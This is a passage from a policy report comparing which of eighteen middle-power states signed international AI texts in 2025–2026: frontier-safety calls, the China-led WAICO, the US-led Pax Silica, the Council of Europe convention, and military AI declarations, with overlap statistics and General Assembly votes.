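| Risk thresholds | None | Promised as future work | A trigger for convening states, undefined | None |
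| International body | Research network | Cooperation between safety institutes | A new institution, to be explored | Existing network |

The two leading AI powers have dropped out as the texts have become more specific. But the American government also changed in January 2025, and the new one was hostile to international texts on AI in general, so the growing demands may not explain why the United States left.

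### The companies and the missing states

The first list of signatories to the Paris Call had ten companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Cohere, Mistral AI, Hugging Face, Synthesia, Black Forest Labs, Sakana AI and Domyn. Google and Meta did not sign, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Only five of the sixteen companies that made the Seoul commitments in 2024 are on the Paris list (Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI). The promises on shutdown therefore cover two of the leading developers but not a third, Google.

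Macron overstated the agreement when he wrote afterwards that he had obtained commitments "from everyone" on the three priorities. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but the United States is not a signatory.

The first list from the Prime Minister of Canada has six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch list, published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The simplest explanation is that these three signed after Canada published its list. Canada did so about an hour before the French president's office, and noted that the statement was open to new endorsements and "is being updated". The Dutch page nonetheless dates all nine signatures to 9 November.

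The Canadian page probably reproduces an earlier draft as well. It lists the urgent priorities as transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add a fourth, verification. It is unclear whether someone added the word at the last moment or Canada left it out by mistake. The difference is worth noticing because, for a government that worries about sovereignty, "verification" is the most sensitive word in either 2026 text.

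Neither the Dutch nor the Canadian list of signatories is complete. The Dutch list omits the four civil-society signatories and Sakana AI, which is based in Tokyo. The Canadian list includes Sakana AI but omits Japan. This report therefore takes the nine states from the Dutch list and the ten companies from the Canadian one.

CeSIA, a French organisation that works on AI safety, objected that the Paris Call is too weak, and Stanciuc's article notes that it sets no shared risk limits. No signatory is known to have replied. Macron could have pointed to the shutdown promise, which goes beyond what any government obtained at Bletchley, but CeSIA would still be right about the limits. Ministers promised in 2024 to work out which risks were too severe to accept, yet two and a half years later neither governments nor companies had agreed on a threshold in any of these texts. Without one, a developer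 can comply fully with the Paris Call and still decide alone when a model is too dangerous to keep running.

### Five states on both lists

Twenty states signed the Call for Control at its launch, and nine are on the Dutch list for the Paris Call. Five are on both lists, about 21% of the 24 states on at least one.

| Group | States |
|---|---|
| Both texts (5) | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Netherlands, Norway |
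| Call for Control at launch only (15) | Australia, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |
| Paris Call only (4) | France, Japan, Sierra Leone, United Kingdom |

The overlap percentage depends on which lists are counted. Including the six states on the Canadian list would make it 5 of 21, or 24%. Late signatures on the Call affect it more. If about 30 states have now signed the Call and none of the newcomers is on the Paris list, the overlap is 5 of 34, or 15%. If France, which has reportedly signed, is the only newcomer on the Paris list, it is 6 of 33, or 18%. If all nine Paris states are among the 30, it is 9 of 30, or 30%.

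The two lists overlap by only 21%, but they are more closely related than the lists of two separate coalitions would be. Since one list has twenty names and the other nine, the overlap could not have exceeded 45%. Nine states drawn at random from the UN's 193 members would on average include about one signatory of the Call for Control, and the Paris list includes five. The Paris signatories also named the Call for Control among the efforts that had laid the groundwork for their own.

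Invitations explain part of the difference. Macron's fifty participants included company bosses and researchers, which left limited room for governments, and no public list shows which governments he invited. Many of the fifteen states that signed only the Call may never have been invited, so their absence does not necessarily mean they declined. Governments could still endorse afterwards, but those not at the meeting would have had to take the initiative. Timing could matter in the other direction for Japan and the United Kingdom, which had seven more weeks of alarming news to consider before Paris.

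The substance of the two texts may explain some of the rest. Three of the four states that signed only in Paris are G7 members with AI companies of their own, whereas Germany is the only G7 member among the fifteen that signed only the Call. The Paris text leaves supervision to national authorities and creates no institution that might inspect companies, which suits governments that can test models themselves. A state without that capacity gets more from the Call, which promises expertise for every region and an international body to do what the state cannot. On this view, both groups want frontier models checked but differ on who should do it.

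Some evidence weighs against drawing the line too sharply. Canada, a G7 member that hosts Cohere, signed both texts. If France did later endorse the Call, a second G7 government with a developer to protect has accepted the idea of exploring an institution. Norway and Britain, which led separate initiatives, also moved closer three days after the Paris meeting. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), their ministers agreed to share methods of testing advanced systems and to look for ways their initiatives could reinforce international cooperation. The statement creates no obligations, but it suggests that Britain's absence from the Norwegian text did not reflect disagreement with that text's aims.

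Britain's signature in Paris is more informative than most because Britain had sided with the United States on both development texts, but in November it signed a text that the United States did not. Britain had said it objected to the Paris Statement because the text was weak on governance and security, which the Paris Call covers. This makes its 2025 explanation somewhat more believable than it seemed after New Delhi, though Britain changed prime ministers in between.

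Five of the eighteen are on neither list: Brazil, India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and South Korea. South Korea's absence is the hardest to explain, because it hosted the summit at which ministers promised to define thresholds for severe risk and signed both of the resulting texts. It may be one of the Call's unnamed late signatories, may have been waiting for Washington, or may not have been invited to Paris.

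## Sovereignty and the choice of partners

A government does not have to give up any sovereignty to sign the Call for Control, but signing one of three other texts means joining an organisation, a group or a treaty. China leads the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO), the United States leads Pax Silica, a group concerned with AI supply chains, and the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has opened a Framework Convention on AI for signature. Joining one of these should be better evidence of how a government ranks sovereignty. But governments use the word to mean at least three things, and one signature can strengthen one of them while weakening another.

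### Three meanings of sovereignty

Sovereignty in its oldest sense is freedom from outside rules, so that no foreign state or international body can tell a government how to regulate AI at home. The New Delhi Declaration protects this kind of sovereignty, and so does a text from the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional group that includes China and Russia. According to Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*, the group's members want to coordinate rules and technical standards "on the basis of respecting national sovereignty".

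A government can keep all of that freedom and still have little control over the data and computing that its hospitals, banks and ministries run on. Brookings describes this as formal sovereignty without practical control. The American export order that led Anthropic to suspend two models showed that a decision in Washington could switch off a service abroad without changing any other country's laws. Chatham House concludes that complete technological independence is out of reach for most countries, although some control and leverage are possible.

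Sovereignty can also mean freedom to choose suppliers. A government has this freedom if it could replace a supplier that raised prices or obeyed an order to stop selling. This depends a good deal on portability, or how easily software and data can move to another company's chips or cloud.

A country can gain control over its AI without gaining more choice of suppliers, and vice versa. Japan's Noetra project, which has attracted investment from 44 companies and organisations, is building Japanese models for robots and factories. This gives Japan more control over its industrial data and the models. But Brookings notes that the project's planned computing cluster will use about 27,500 Nvidia processors, which leaves it exposed to American law.

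### The World AI Cooperation Organisation

Twenty-nine countries, including China, signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and promotes cooperation and global governance. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a telecommunications body of former Soviet states, includes wider access to AI technologies and services among WAICO's objectives. Forum Macao's *Brazil and China among founding members of international organisation for AI co-operation* (2026) also lists joint research.

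These are aims, and the ministry's summary lists no obligations for members. China made the most specific promises. Starr (2026), in *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group*, reports that it plans 5,000 training places over five years, centres for applying AI in several regions, and wider access to its AI weather-warning platform. If WAICO's other members shared the training places equally, each would get about 27 a year, which is useful but hardly enough to make a country dependent on China.

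Four of the eighteen middle powers signed in July: Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and South Africa. Eight more countries, none among the eighteen, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). China now counts 38 founding members, and 37 of them signed in July, so the remaining founder could be a fifth middle power.

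Indonesia's government has explained its choice more fully than most. Its deputy communications minister called WAICO part of "equitable technology transfer", and its coordinating economics minister, Airlangga Hartarto, said it was "not necessarily at odds" with Pax Silica (both according to Starr). On this account, Indonesia wants more control over its own AI and does not think it has chosen a side. Russia's deputy prime minister gave a different reason for signing, saying he hoped to use membership to promote Russian AI abroad. WAICO's founders therefore include countries that hope to supply AI as well as countries that want to acquire it.

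WAICO's agreement does not appear to be in force. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was the first country to ratify and that work to set up the organisation was continuing, according to Yicai's *中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). None of the four middle powers is known to have ratified it.

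WAICO's effect on sovereignty depends on what sovereignty means. Members seem to give up very little freedom from outside rules, at least until the organisation starts writing standards. They may gain some control through training and research. Their choice of suppliers widens if membership brings Chinese offers they would not otherwise have had, but could narrow if the United States penalises them for joining.

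### Pax Silica

Seven countries signed the Pax Silica Declaration when the initiative began in December 2025: Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, lists 25 signatories as of August 2026. Starr's July list has 24 (23 states and the EU). Ten of the eighteen middle powers are on Starr's list: Australia, Germany, India, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom.

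The signatories of the *Pax Silica Declaration* affirm a shared commitment to prosperity, technological progress and economic security, and call a reliable supply chain "indispensable" to that security. They cooperate on minerals, energy, chips, manufacturing and AI infrastructure, and try to rely less on suppliers they consider vulnerable. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean defends the initiative but reports criticism that it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States.

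A separate American text, the AI Opportunity Statement of June 2026, has 35 signatories. They commit to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). This is an odd commitment for a government that prizes freedom from outside rules, since it is a promise to another government about its own future laws. American officials object to global governance as an intrusion on sovereignty, yet states that sign this text also agree to limit how they regulate. The limit is mild because the promise isn't legally binding.

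In January 2026 Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state who runs the initiative, promised working groups based on each partner's expertise, in remarks published by the Hudson Institute. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reports that the November text, the San Francisco Declaration, provides for five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions. The Russian state outlet Sputnik's *美国与其他九个国家签署保护人工智能技术的宣言* (2026), citing the State Department, says that the signatories will jointly protect the goods, software, materials and knowledge in the supply chain, along with ports, communications and energy supply. They also want to stop unauthorised transfers of technology, which could eventually mean agreeing on who may not buy it.

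Only ten countries signed in San Francisco: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). Seven of them are among the eighteen. Germany, the Netherlands and Norway had signed the original declaration but not this one, and no EU member signed it. It is unknown whether they objected to the text, were still settling a European position or had not been asked.

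France has not signed Pax Silica itself, and according to Brookings it at first opposed the EU's participation. The Commission nevertheless signed for the EU in June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). France's early opposition is better evidence of its views than the absence of its signature, because it took that position against its partners' wishes. The opposition also fits President Macron's remark about dependence, quoted by Chatham House, that "there is no such thing as happy vassalage".

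Canada's absence is harder to interpret. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* lists it as a guest in the initiative's early months, alongside the EU, Taiwan and the OECD. The EU has since signed, but Canada has not. The critics Bean reports treat Canada as excluded from the initiative. If they are right, Canada has not declined to join.

Pax Silica's signatories tend to rely on the United States for defence and trade, while the United States depends much less on them as export markets. Defence ties here include hosting an American base, having a framework agreement on defence cooperation or belonging to a defence pact. The pattern is similar among the eighteen, where seven of the ten US treaty allies signed Pax Silica but only three of the eight non-allies did. Four of the non-allies joined WAICO, and no ally is known to have done so. Alliance with the United States made almost no difference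 to who signed the Call for Control.

Helberg described looking for "capable partners", so the list of signatories reflects Washington's choices as well as their own. Some governments may also have joined for a share of the investment and infrastructure, so allies did not necessarily sign because they had to. Still, a state that relies on American protection would find it hard to refuse, so its signature is weak evidence that it prefers American suppliers.

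### The Council of Europe convention

The Framework Convention on AI is the only one of the three that is mainly about rules. It legally binds its parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, so they give up some of their freedom from outside rules. It barely affects their choice of suppliers, since they can still buy chips and models from anyone.

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI leaves its parties free to act in security and defence, where many governments most value their freedom. A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, provided that those activities comply with international law and respect its democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence. An intelligence service's use of AI can therefore be exempt from duties that a welfare office would have to meet.

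The convention also lets each party choose whether to apply its principles to private actors, such as companies, or address the risks from them by other measures. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* shows that Norway declared on the day it signed that it would apply the principles to private actors. This declaration is more informative than Norway's signature, because Norway turned down an easier option that the text offered. The EU also declared that it would apply the principles to private actors, through the AI Act it had already passed.

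By October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed the convention. Four of the eighteen had signed: Canada, Japan, Norway and the United Kingdom. Canada and Japan both signed on 11 February 2025, the last day of the Paris summit, which probably influenced the timing. France, Germany and the Netherlands have not signed separately, but the EU's participation covers matters within its powers. Türkiye, a Council of Europe member, has not signed.

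The convention is not in force. Only the EU has ratified it, on 15 May 2026, and it needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. If Canada, Japan, Norway and the United Kingdom all ratified, the convention would have five ratifications but only two from member states.

The two binding agreements have therefore had less practical effect so far than Pax Silica, which is not binding. This is partly because WAICO is only a few months old. But the convention has been open for signature for more than two years, and a government that signed in 2024 and still has not ratified it has shown only mild enthusiasm.

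### Joining rival frameworks

The table shows where each of the eighteen stands on these texts.

| States | WAICO | Pax Silica | San Francisco Declaration | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, United Kingdom | No | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Australia, India, Singapore, South Korea, United Arab Emirates | No | Signed | Signed | No |
| Norway | No | Signed | No | Signed |
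| Germany, Netherlands | No | Signed | No | Through the EU |
| France | No | Through the EU | No | Through the EU |
| Canada | No | No | No | Signed |
| Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, South Africa | Signed | No | No | No |
| Saudi Arabia, Türkiye | No | No | No | No |

None of the eighteen has joined both WAICO and Pax Silica, which is surprising because analysts often describe middle powers as hedgers. A government that hedges keeps ties with both powers to protect itself against risk. In return, it gives up the trust and privileges that a close ally would get, and it gives up more when a power starts to insist on loyalty.

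South Korea, Singapore and India, the three hedgers in Tran's paper, all signed both Pax Silica texts, and none signed the Chinese one. On supply chains, at least, they have hedged less than Tran suggests. But they may still hedge in other ways. The San Francisco text imposes no immediate trade restrictions, so they can keep trading with China. India also chaired BRICS, which includes China, the same year it joined Pax Silica.

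Membership of either group is also a poor guide to a government's views on frontier risk. Six of the ten Pax Silica members among the eighteen signed the Call for Control at its launch, as did two of the four WAICO members.

Of the at least 59 states on one list or the other, Kazakhstan is the only one known to have joined both, so formal double membership is very rare. Georgia signed both the Council of Europe convention and the WAICO agreement, but these are not really rivals, because the convention does not cover whose technology a country should use.

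Southeast Asia is split between the two groups. Seven ASEAN members (Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar and Vietnam) have signed the WAICO agreement, and two, the Philippines and Singapore, have signed Pax Silica. Fortune's *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* (2026) argues that the region can still work with both sides if it gets better organised. ASEAN has members in each group, but none in both. Singapore's place in the American group helps Indonesia only if Singapore shares some of what it gets there, and so far there is little sign that ASEAN members bargain together. Asia Society's *ASEAN Hedges With Pax Silica* argues that the region is too fragmented to do so and may move towards the American side on critical minerals, perhaps in exchange for better terms.

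Pressure from the United States and China makes hedging harder. Dylan Loh, who studies foreign policy at Singapore's Nanyang Technological University, said that Washington and Beijing were now "much more prepared" to press the region publicly, according to NTU (2026). Once a power presents membership as a choice between two sides, a signature meant as a modest economic step becomes a statement of loyalty. Governments also face pressure at home. In August 2026, people marched in Manila against Pax Silica, which their government had joined.

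### Does joining both keep options open?

Supporters of double membership say that it gives a country an alternative if one partner turns hostile. Sceptics reply that it makes the country dependent on two foreign powers instead of one. Which side is right depends on whether the two partners can replace each other.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose each of the two powers independently has a 20% chance of cutting a country off in the next few years. A country with one partner then faces a 20% chance of losing what it needs.

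- If it has two partners and either can supply everything it needs, it is in trouble only if both cut it off, and the chance of that is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%.
- If it needs chips from one and something different from the other, losing either partner does damage. The chance of that is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8, or 36%.

Joining both might also annoy both powers. If either partner could replace the other, that would be worth risking until each power's chance of cutting the country off rose to about 45%. At that point, the chance of losing both would be about 20% (0.45 × 0.45), the same as the risk with one partner. If the partners can't replace each other, annoying them only adds to the risk.

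Pax Silica and WAICO look more like the second case. Pax Silica deals with chips, minerals and infrastructure, and WAICO with training, research and access to services. The "different orientations and priorities" that Airlangga cites make double membership acceptable, but they also make it poor insurance. If the United States stopped selling chips to Kazakhstan, training places in China would not replace them.

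But the sceptics also overstate their case. A country that lost its WAICO membership today would lose rather little, so joining has not yet made anyone dependent on China. Dependence comes mainly from what a country's companies and ministries buy. Brookings points out that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are close to the frontier and very cheap. A government can download one without joining WAICO and keep it even if relations with China collapse. This is a better hedge than a second membership, but it doesn't appear on any list of signatories.

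Kazakhstan's two signatures therefore probably mean that neither group was demanding much yet in July 2026. The draft State Department letter that Reuters reported in August would change that, since it rules out combining Pax Silica with "duplicative" initiatives. If Washington sent it and Kazakhstan had to leave one group, its choice would be much better evidence of its priorities than either signature.

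The same letter could matter even to governments that have no interest in WAICO. Brookings notes that the draft never names China and is worded broadly enough to cover joint projects among middle powers. Brookings wants Japan, South Korea and European countries to run such projects, sharing the cost of large training runs and computing while each decides how to use the results. These countries have more bargaining power than most because American chip companies need their memory, materials and lithography machines (which print circuits onto silicon). They would also have the most to lose if the United States treated a shared project as disloyal, perhaps by attaching conditions to sales of advanced processors.

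## Military AI

Signing a text on military AI is harder for a government than signing most civilian ones. The government may be limiting its own forces, and when the United States stays out, an American ally also risks annoying the country that protects it. Civilian texts mostly avoid both problems. The Council of Europe's convention does not cover national defence, and the most concrete demands in the Call for Control fall on companies. If a government that wants limits on frontier developers also accepts limits on its own army, its concern about safety is more believable.

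### Three summits

Two middle powers, the Netherlands and South Korea, have led a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Each summit produced a non-binding text.

| Summit | Text | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
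| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 at launch, 45 on the latest list | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The totals for the first two summits come from RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026). Horowitz and Kahn put both at about sixty.

The Hague and Seoul texts mostly established what the problems were. The Seoul text had more practical guidelines than its predecessor, according to Lee's *South Korea summit announces ‘blueprint’ for using AI in the military*. Its most specific passage was on nuclear weapons. IBNS's *China declines to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* reported that endorsers agreed people should keep control of, and stay involved in, all decisions about using these weapons.

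The A Coruña text, which REAIM (2026) published in full, is far more detailed. Endorsers invite governments, companies and others to do the following, among much else:

- review the legality of AI-enabled weapons, and test systems for the particular uses the military has in mind
- keep audit trails, report incidents and set clear chains of command, so that people remain responsible for what a system does
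- appoint a national official for the subject, such as a Chief Responsible AI Officer
- share information on national policies, explore visits to one another's facilities and consider crisis hotlines or similar arrangements

They also list loss of control as a risk and warn that capabilities, "including Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) or even Artificial Superintelligence (ASI)", could outpace methods of assurance. Two weeks later, endorsers of the New Delhi Declaration did not have to accept any similar statement.

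The demands in the A Coruña text are still mild. States should take the confidence-building steps "on a voluntary basis and as appropriate", and share information only where this is consistent with national security. Weapons reviews should follow states' existing legal obligations. The text omits the nuclear passage from Seoul. An expert commission attached to the summits had recommended a legally binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, a permanent dialogue and a central network of experts. According to RSIS, the text includes none of the three.

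South Korea signed at A Coruña, though accounts differ. The official list from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs includes it, and Waldersee named it among the signatories on the closing day. A refusal would have been odd, since South Korea hosted the Seoul summit and has sponsored UN resolutions on military AI with the Netherlands.

### Why fewer states signed

Comparing 35 signatures with 60 overstates the fall, because ten states signed late. The drop to 45 is about a quarter.

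Lower attendance accounts for roughly half of the fall in endorsements. According to Lee, 96 countries sent government representatives to Seoul and 85 sent them to A Coruña. If the share of endorsers had stayed the same, A Coruña would have produced about 53 endorsements. Delay may also have contributed. The South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs had expected the A Coruña summit on 11 and 12 September 2025, but it took place five months later, and RSIS thinks the process lost momentum in between.

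Most commentary has focused on Washington. Delegates mentioned transatlantic tension to Waldersee, and Horowitz and Kahn noted that the American and Chinese delegations were much smaller than in Seoul. RSIS also cites European alarm at a possible American annexation of Greenland.

The official list gives this explanation little support among the eighteen states. All ten of the sample's American allies in NATO and the Asia-Pacific are on it (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, South Korea, Türkiye and the United Kingdom), although the United States is not. Kenya and Singapore are also on the list. The six missing states (Brazil, India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates) are all outside those alliances, and five of them are the sample's only BRICS members. Doubts about Washington could have delayed some allies, as the late signatures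 might suggest, but they can't explain why Brazil or South Africa stayed off the list.

The explanation fits eastern Europe better. The five EU members missing from the list of endorsers are Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia. The first four border Russia and depend heavily on American protection, so they had reason to avoid both offending Washington and accepting limits on weapons they might need. But Finland, Norway and Ukraine also border Russia, and all three endorsed.

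A rival explanation for the fall in signatures is the text itself. Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who advised on the process, told Waldersee that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even non-binding ones. Just Security's *Artificial Urgency* (2026) similarly argues that the absence of China, Russia, Israel and the United States cannot be separated from the shift to more specific measures. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the underlying problem as a "prisoner's dilemma", in which every government might be safer if all showed restraint, but each fears being the only one to do so.

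I find it hard to see how the A Coruña text could have tied many hands, given its qualifications.

The minister of one endorsing government had just described the dilemma. Britain also endorsed, and its plans for military AI have kept growing. In August 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham signed a partnership in Kyiv that covers AI-enabled military capabilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *The UK and Ukraine have signed a declaration on AI-enabled military capabilities*). By October his government had strengthened its commitment to military AI, according to Cole and Wilkinson (2026) in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*. Concrete wording may still have mattered to governments that expected a stricter text to follow.

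Some observers thought governments had moved their attention to the UN General Assembly, which has discussed military AI since 2024. RSIS calls this misleading, because the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored the Assembly's resolutions to take the summits' ideas to more states.

Just Security found no official statement from any state explaining why it did or did not endorse. These explanations therefore all come from observers or from delegates speaking about other countries.

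### The American declaration

The United States launched its own text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, in February 2023. Its ten measures resemble those of A Coruña. Joint Base San Antonio, an American military installation, lists among them auditable systems with well-defined uses, rigorous testing, the ability to detect and avoid unintended behaviour, and senior review of high-consequence applications. Under the first measure, states should make sure their armed forces adopt the principles. The Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* takes this to mean work inside defence ministries as well as political endorsement.

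Support for the US initiative grew quickly at first. By November 2023, 45 foreign governments had joined the United States, up from 31 earlier, according to Fox Business' *US initiative for 'responsible' military use of AI picks up support*. By March 2024, 54 states had endorsed it. That month they met at the first plenary, hosted by the State Department, and planned three working groups, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). No later total is well established. The initiative seems to have gone quiet under the Trump administration, since Horowitz and Kahn refer to its capacity-building as work "previously done" and suggest that the summits take over some of it.

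Wang's *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join* lists nine of the eighteen among the prominent members: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. All nine later endorsed the A Coruña text, although Washington stayed away. They accepted similar principles with and without US sponsorship, which suggests a settled position on military AI more than a habit of following the United States.

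None of the eighteen is known to have accepted the American Declaration and then stayed off the A Coruña list. Norway, Kenya and Türkiye are on the A Coruña list but not among Wang's examples. Wang named only some of the 45, so this doesn't show that they refused the Declaration. Several states outside the sample backed only one of the two texts. The United States, for example, wrote the Declaration but did not endorse the A Coruña text. Bahrain, which was to help chair the Declaration's working groups, is also missing from the A Coruña list, although it signed both the Call for Control and the Paris Call.

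### Votes at the General Assembly

The General Assembly has held recorded votes on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, and on military AI in general.

In December 2023 the Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. India voted against it, along with Russia, Belarus and Mali. China, Israel, Türkiye, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates abstained. South Korea, which faces a heavily armed neighbour, voted in favour, as did most American allies.

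India's vote is especially informative because the resolution required so little, mainly that the Secretary-General collect states' views in a report. India said the subject belonged with the group of experts that meets in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), and that a second process would duplicate its work. That is a respectable procedural reason, but it also suits a state that wants to keep its military options open, because the Geneva group works by consensus, so any member can block it.

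The next resolution on autonomous weapons passed in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. India switched to abstaining, while Israel, Türkiye and Saudi Arabia abstained again. In December 2025 the vote was 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, and the United States, which had supported the two earlier resolutions, joined Russia and Israel in opposition. Stop Killer Robots' undated notice *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives a figure that matches none of the three votes and may refer to the 2026 session. Support among governments has been broad and stable on every count, even as the American position changed.

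Türkiye differs from its usual partners more than the other American allies in the sample do. It endorsed the A Coruña text and signed the Call for Control, but abstained on the autonomous weapons resolution when most NATO members voted for it. Türkiye is a major exporter of armed drones, so a treaty on autonomous weapons might limit its industry as well as its forces.

The resolutions on military AI in general are less divisive. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly passed the Dutch and South Korean text by 159 votes to 2 (Russia and North Korea), with 5 abstentions. Its disarmament committee approved a successor on 6 November 2025 with "overwhelming support", according to Lee's *Two ROK-led resolutions simultaneously adopted at UNGA 1st committee*. The new text provided for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026, which *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury,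 2026) treats as a new forum for the subject.

Agreement broke down over nuclear weapons. In 2025 the Assembly also passed a resolution on the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons, and RSIS reports that every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained, including Britain, France and India among the eighteen. The United States had endorsed the Seoul passage on human control of nuclear weapons a year earlier, under a different president. Britain and France could endorse the A Coruña text in February 2026 without this difficulty because it no longer included the Seoul passage.

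### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

Governments came closest to accepting binding limits in November 2026, when the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) held their review conference in Geneva. Deen's *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026) reports that the UN Secretary-General had urged them to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". They did not agree to negotiate one. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the experts will instead spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, and that states will decide afterwards whether to make it binding.

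Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the campaign for a binding protocol. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported negotiating one or were open to it. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war were enough. Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate.

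Consensus rules make it hard to tell who opposed a treaty, because one vocal objector lets others stay quiet. AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker outcome to Russia, while JURIST attributes it to Russia and the United States. BriefTea's *Russia blocks UN treaty on autonomous weapons, defying 100+ nations*, a short digest of a Guardian report, adds that Britain, France and Germany also resisted being bound. A digest is weak evidence, but the claim fits the three governments' preference for voluntary texts elsewhere.

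### Safety signatories and their own forces

Whether signatories of civilian safety texts also accept military limits depends on how binding the limits are. The table shows where the eighteen states on the Call for Control (at launch) and the Paris Call stand on the A Coruña text.

| Civilian texts on frontier risk, 2026 | Endorsed A Coruña | Absent from A Coruña list |
|---|---|---|
| Signed at least one (13) | 11 | 2: South Africa, United Arab Emirates |
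| Signed neither (5) | 1: South Korea | 4: Brazil, India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia |

The association is strong for such a small sample, since an overlap this large would occur about 2% of the time if the two choices were unrelated. But alliances account for much of it. Nine of the thirteen safety signatories are American allies in NATO or the Asia-Pacific, and all nine endorsed at A Coruña. Among the eight states outside those alliances, two of the four safety signatories endorsed, and none of the other four did. These are too few cases to tell whether the overlap reflects concern about safety or membership of a diplomatic circle that signs most of the same texts.

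Support for limits on military AI drops when the limits could become binding. Türkiye signed the Call for Control but abstained in the vote on autonomous weapons. Britain and France signed the Paris Call, which includes a promise of mechanisms to shut models down, but neither supported the resolution on AI and nuclear weapons. If the Guardian's account is right, both also resisted a binding rule on autonomous weapons, as did Germany, which had signed the Call for Control.

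Brazil has done nearly the opposite. It is missing from the lists for the Call for Control, the Paris Call and A Coruña, yet it helped lead the push for a treaty that would bind its own forces. Its government may prefer rules made at the UN, where every state takes part, to texts that a few governments draft and then open for signature. Brazil's missing signatures do not mean that it cares little about limits on military AI.

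## Eighteen states compared across the texts

Brazil is missing from the lists for the Call for Control and the A Coruña text, yet it campaigned for a binding treaty in Geneva. A researcher who looked only at the lists or only at the campaign would misjudge its government. The table below compares all eighteen states across eight texts. It covers only texts that governments sign or join individually, so it leaves out UN votes and UNESCO's consensus adoption.

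### The table

- **Signed** means that the state is on the list and did not clearly join after the launch.
- **Later** means that it joined after the launch.
- **Declined** means that it was free to sign and has not done so.
- **Not invited** means that the text was closed to it.
- **EU** means that the European Union signed and the state did not sign separately.
- **Unknown** means that the state is missing from the list, and no public source settles whether it refused, was slow or never had an invitation.

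| State | Paris Statement | New Delhi Declaration | Call for Control | Paris Call | WAICO | Pax Silica | Council of Europe convention | A Coruña text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
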